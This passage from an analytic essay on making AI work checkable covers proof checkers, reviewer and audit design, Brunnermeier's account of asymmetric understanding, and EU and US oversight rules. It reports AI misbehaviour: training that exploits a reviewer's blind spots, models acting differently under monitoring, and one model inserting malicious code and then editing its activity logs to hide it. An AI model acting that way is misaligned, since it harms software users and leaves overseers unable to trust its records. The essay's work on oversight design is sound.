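There is also a practical case for using results before anyone understands them. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that proof checkers let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them with confidence. Someone who uses a checked piece needs to know what it states but not why it is true. Axiom Math's paper extended the method of Alpöge and Claude to a wider class of functions, only nine days after the original proof came out.

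Waiting for people to understand everything would slow research down. Dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, accepts this for mathematics but expects that research could still go much faster even with a human brain involved.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the best reason not to separate results from understanding, which is that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, choosing between the rows of the Fermat table takes some knowledge of the problem. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually easy case because mathematicians agreed on the question long ago, without knowing the answer. On a new problem, the overseer has to understand a good deal just to ask for the right theorem.

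Mistakes in what people ask for can also spread. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but warn that a hurried effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, a faulty definition could enter a shared library and thousands of later proofs could depend on it.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as they have received it for new proofs. This would reward explanatory work, which a proof checker's kernel doesn't require. It would also need human judges, since no program can certify that an explanation has helped someone understand.

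### From proofs to programs

Proofs and programs have a lot in common. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) notes that Lean can be seen as a programming language, and hopes that research on how people understand software might help with mathematics. Methods for checking proofs also apply to programs, because a developer can state what a program should do and then prove that it does so for every possible input. The proof checker Con-leche is well suited to this treatment because what people want from a proof checker is already a mathematical statement.

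Most requirements are harder to state completely. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts its customer list, and writes the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a kernel would accept a proof that it does. The company could add that the output must contain the same names as the input, but a program that met both requirements could still take a week to run or send a copy of the list to a stranger.

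Tests have the same weakness, and they also cover only the inputs that someone tried. The model that Wen and colleagues trained wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. A formal proof would have ruled out those failures if the full requirement had been written in Lean, but it wouldn't have guaranteed any behavior that nobody had specified.

A computer could prove Jayanne 4's guaranteed minimum from its formula, but it could not prove that the guarantor would be able to pay or that the product was a good choice for the saver.

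### Letting an AI read what people can't

When nobody can write a complete requirement, an overseer might ask another AI model to review the work. A model can read a large program in the time a person takes to read a few pages, and it may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. But it makes mistakes that a kernel doesn't. Roytburg and colleagues' weak checkers did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. A stronger reviewer would presumably do better, but even a very good one would struggle with the Riemann proof. Nanoda checked almost 1.5 million declarations, which are the definitions and results that the proof depends on. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise about 15 false alarms.

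False alarms matter less if people can check them quickly. If a reviewer reports that a program crashes when the customer list is empty, the overseer can run it on an empty list to see. The overseer can then judge the report even if the reviewer is often wrong and the program is far too long to read. Kiran Gopinathan similarly reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a small proof of a contradiction, so people could see that something had gone wrong without understanding the Collatz conjecture.

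If the reviewer finds nothing, the overseer's only evidence that the work is sound is the reviewer's approval. That may be good evidence if the reviewer has caught most natural errors in similar work. It becomes weaker if the producer can keep trying until the reviewer approves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version of a flawed program has an independent 5% chance of passing review. The table shows the probability that at least one version passes.

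| Versions submitted | One reviewer | Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots | Two reviewers with identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% | 92% |

Two copies of the same model would be close to the last column. A kernel without bugs never accepts a false proof, no matter how many it checks. The failed proofs Claude may have discarded before proving the Riemann hypothesis therefore don't make the final one less reliable.

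Real attempts to pass review aren't independent. A reviewer that has recognised a flaw may reject every version that contains it, which forces the producer to fix it. But when a training process learns from each approval, the reviewer becomes another evaluator to satisfy, and training can find its blind spots much faster than chance would, as happened with the small verifiers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments.

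A reviewer that explains its objections can help the producer either fix a flaw or disguise it. To tell which happened, the overseer needs a check the producer hasn't been able to practise against, such as new tests or an expert's close reading of a random sample.

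## What should a legibility requirement for AI demand?

The French regulator can require a warning on a complicated structured product, but the bank still earns more from selling it than from selling a simple one. An AI developer has more control than the regulator because it decides what training rewards. If tangled programs score too well, the developer can lower their scores before the next round of training.

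### How a training run differs from a bank

Kirchner and colleagues used their control over the reward to penalise muddled but correct solutions as heavily as wrong ones. But developers also sell their models, and customers may pay more for accuracy than for clarity. A government that wanted clearer output would have to influence the reward from outside. Brunnermeier suggests that financial supervisors could vet banks' AI models much as they vet the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

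Fines and dismissals deter people who know they are breaking a rule, but a model may not detect the flaws in its work, and it has no career to lose. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system that must keep its value-at-risk low. Value-at-risk is a loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed, and it doesn't measure how much larger the rare losses are. Training could therefore favour positions that almost never lose money but lose heavily when they do, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

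Developers can also tell their paid evaluators to reject work that is hard to follow, and the evaluators lose no wages by doing so. In the earlier worked example, rejecting some of the complex work unread was enough to remove the advantage of producing it. Developers don't have this control over users who casually rate a chatbot.

The bank's overseer has one advantage over the overseer of an AI model. Crédit Agricole could have explained Fixeo's formula in terms its customers already knew, but an AI model may rely on concepts that people don't have.

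### When only one side understands the other

Brunnermeier wrote about this problem for the August 2026 gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole. In the paper's definition, a person understands something, relative to a question, if no further correct detail would change the answer by more than an agreed tolerance. In symbols,

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

where M is the person's picture of the thing, M′ is any correct and more detailed picture, a is the answer each one gives, i is any change of circumstances that the question covers, and ε is the tolerance. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists worked out its mechanism only in 1971. The discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition they had understood it well enough all along.

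*Asymmetric understanding* exists when one party understands how a second party will respond, but the second party's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators took for a mistake but that helped it win. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the logic of the move, but AI may produce strategies that people can't work out. Aspirin's effects are stable, so doctors could rely on observed results, but an AI agent may adapt to whoever is observing it.

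Audits normally help an employer because the employer can interpret the findings. Brunnermeier argues that they help less if nobody can translate how the agent decides into human terms. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the same opaque process produces the explanation and the agent may gain nothing by being truthful. Pre-release tests are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise them. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they saw signs of monitoring, but notes that researchers had designed those situations to provoke this.

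This objection is stronger against auditing how a model decides than against auditing what it produces. An expert can run a program on new inputs, or check a calculation, without knowing anything about the model that produced it. A legibility requirement can therefore succeed even if the model itself remains opaque. It helps less with a trading agent, whose decisions may make sense only as parts of a strategy that nobody can understand.

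In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Rajan asked whether people are any easier to explain or align than AI. Financial firms already deal with people they can't understand by demanding collateral, making them share losses and limiting how much they can trade. A limit on what an AI agent may spend or delete would similarly contain the damage, even if no one understood the agent. Making the agent share losses is harder because a model owns nothing, but the law could make the company behind it pay.

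Brunnermeier recommends strict, simple rules, because a finely tuned rule gives a cleverer opponent more to exploit. The argument draws on a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, paying a fixed share of output gives the best protection against the worst case. Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and calls them a retreat. Simplicity alone is also not enough, since banks got around France's blunt limit of three mechanisms.

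Brunnermeier's other main proposal is to keep a slow trading venue without AI traders as a fallback, so that people retain their trading skills and can still trade if the fast venue fails. This would make the market less efficient in normal times. A company that relies on AI-written software could similarly keep an older program its staff understand and run it occasionally.

### Removing complexity that nobody needs

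Some tasks may require work that people can't follow, and no rule will make that work simple. But a lot of the complexity in AI output seems unnecessary, like most of the 17 million lines in the first Riemann proof. A legibility requirement can target this unnecessary complexity even in tasks where some complexity has to stay.

An overseer may be unable to find a simpler version, but a developer can train a capable model to look for one. If that model also fails, the complexity is more likely to be necessary. This search works best when a computer can confirm that the two versions do the same job, as Lean's kernel did for the long and short Riemann proofs. If the developer can compare two programs only on a set of tests, the shorter one may leave out something the tests don't cover. For example, a shorter payroll program might pass every test but pay everyone wrongly on 29 February.

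### Reject what the evaluator cannot follow

The simplest requirement is for evaluators to reject anything they can't follow in the time they have. This mostly hurts people who need complicated work, because they lose correct answers along with flawed ones. The best evidence for this approach is Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, which made solutions easier to judge but less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

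A model can satisfy this requirement with answers that are clear but wrong, like those of the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators can reject only what they realise they don't understand, so a developer needs another way to check whether they understand the model's work.

### Limit size or structure

A limit on length or on the number of branches in a program is easy to enforce because a computer can do the counting. It burdens the producer and users whose tasks need more than the limit allows. Producers can evade it by moving complexity to where nobody counts it, as banks did with custom indices. A model could hide complexity in an outside library or squeeze several operations into one line. For written reasoning, Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that a length limit might backfire.

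It may be better to limit how much depends on any single part. Belgium rejects formulas in which a tiny change in the index greatly changes the payout, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues want arguments that hold despite a few errors. An overseer could similarly refuse a recommendation that would change if any one of its twelve sources were wrong. The evidence for limits on size or structure comes from finance, and none of the AI studies tested whether a size limit leads reviewers to approve fewer faulty programs.

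### Test the reviewer

An overseer can turn Brunnermeier's definition into a test of whether a reviewer understands a program. Suppose the program calculates the total for a customer's order. The overseer chooses the circumstances that matter, such as refunds and foreign currencies, and a tolerance, such as one wrong prediction in 20. The reviewer then must predict the program's output for 20 new orders before running it.

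A short test is easy to pass by luck. Someone who would mispredict 10% of all orders has a 39% chance of making no more than one mistake in 20. With 60 orders and three mistakes allowed, the chance of passing falls to 14%. Brunnermeier notes that no number of correct answers can fully confirm a claim to understand something, though a counterexample can refute it.

Alternatively, the overseer can plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Both tests require time and skill from the overseer. If the producer writes the tests instead, it can make them easy, as many French firms did with their questionnaires for clients. Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, so an overseer should include mistakes found in earlier work. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people judged solutions, but they didn't study whether requiring reviewers to pass such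 a test would prevent false acceptances.

### Audit a random sample

An overseer who can't examine everything closely can examine a few pieces chosen at random and penalize flaws in them heavily. The next example extends the earlier worked one, using the case in which half of the work is correct and evaluators reject 10% of complex work unread. They accept 55% of the work if all of it is simple and 72% if all of it is complex. Accepted flawed pieces make up 5% of all the work in the simple style and 27% in the complex style.

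The model earns one point for each accepted piece. The developer then pays experts to examine a random share p of the accepted pieces. If a piece is flawed, the experts notice 90% of the time, whatever its style, and the developer deducts F points. The model's average score per piece is

simple style: 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.9 × p × F

complex style: 0.72 − 0.27 × 0.9 × p × F

The complex style no longer gives the model a net gain when p × F is above about 0.86. A model that could identify which pieces were flawed might use the complex style only for those. To remove that incentive, p × F has to be above about 1.11. The table assumes that each audit costs $200 and that the model submits 10,000 pieces in the complex style.

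| Share of accepted work audited | Cost of audits | Deduction needed if the model uses one style for everything | Deduction needed if it complicates only flawed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14,400 | 86 | 111 |
| 5% | $72,000 | 17 | 22 |
| 20% | $288,000 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 100% | $1,440,000 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

Auditing 5% of the work is enough if the developer deducts at least 17 points for each flaw. The developer could audit less and deduct more, because a model can't go bankrupt the way a bank facing a large fine might, but rarer deductions would guide training less reliably. With a 1% audit, the experts would find only about 24 flawed pieces among the 10,000, compared with about 120 in a 5% audit, and training might respond to something else those 24 happened to have in common.

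The developer bears the cost, which falls as the model improves. If 70% of the work were correct, a deduction of about 10 points would be enough at 5%. Flaws that the experts also miss are a harder problem. If the experts noticed only 45% of flaws, the deductions would have to double, and training would still favour whichever flaws they never notice.

The developer should choose the sample only after the model has finished, so that the model can't behave differently on the pieces that will be checked. Brunnermeier similarly argues that genuine randomness, within announced limits, is the only kind of vagueness that capable AI agents can't learn to exploit. The auditors also need records that the model can't alter. Brunnermeier describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then edited its earlier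 activity to make it look harmless.

Using several AI models as auditors would be cheaper, and they might notice different things. Rajan asked three models to rewrite a nursery rhyme and got three different verses. But models that write differently could still overlook the same bug.

The closest evidence for audits comes from the run in which Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test. The improvement they found supports basing the reward on a better check. But they tested every program automatically, so the result doesn't support checking only a small sample.

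### Require a certificate

A developer could also accept only work that comes with a proof a computer can check. The producer has to write the proof, and the overseer has to state exactly what it should prove, which is the harder job for most software. The producer can exploit whatever that statement leaves out. Such a proof is excellent evidence for mathematics and for programs with a precise specification, but most other requirements are too hard to write down completely.

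### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act currently requires high-risk systems, which include AI used to assess credit or job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These systems must come with clear instructions that state their accuracy and known risks.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though uses such as policing and border control may be exempt.

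None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit and employment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep other systems exempt by releasing them just before the deadline and not significantly changing their design.

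The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to AI more generally. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not this article, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before December 2027.

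Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. Jin and colleagues' receivers knew that long reports usually hid low numbers, and still trusted their own sums. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness duty hard to enforce, and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and surroundings cause the bias. Brunnermeier argues that people who have to approve too many decisions start approving everything, and that approval of a decision they can't understand makes someone liable without giving anyone control.

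Testing reviewers would make the oversight duty more concrete. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of automation bias and a proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no pass mark for either. The high-risk rules also generally wouldn't cover a model that writes ordinary business software or mathematical proofs, even if its work were very hard to check.

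### What American lenders have to explain

American credit law sets a narrower requirement that is easier to check. The rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

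*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without saying that it was too short. An applicant can use this to correct a wrong address history, but can't tell whether the model treated that history sensibly.

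Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to give. One method the commentary accepts compares the applicant's scores with the averages for people who barely passed, and another uses the averages for everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant scored 20 points for income and 5 for length of residence. If people who barely passed averaged 25 and 15, the applicant fell furthest short on residence. If all applicants averaged 40 and 18, the biggest shortfall was in income. Both methods assume each factor has its own score. In a neural network the factors interact, so the lender has to estimate how much each one mattered, and Brunnermeier warns that such estimates may not reveal how the model reached its decision.

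Visbanking's *CFPB* reports that a 2022 CFPB circular on complex algorithms required lenders to give specific reasons even if they didn't fully understand their own models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same kind of notice and dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The circulars were guidance, so withdrawing them left the underlying duty in place.

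The CFPB changed its fair lending rules in April 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* lists three main changes, to discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. The duty to give reasons is not among them. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to block the new rule.

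Lenders that use AI therefore still have to give specific reasons, but they may face less pressure to do it well. When the CFPB withdrew its guidance, it also said it was reducing enforcement to what the law strictly requires, and that state and other federal authorities share many of its powers.
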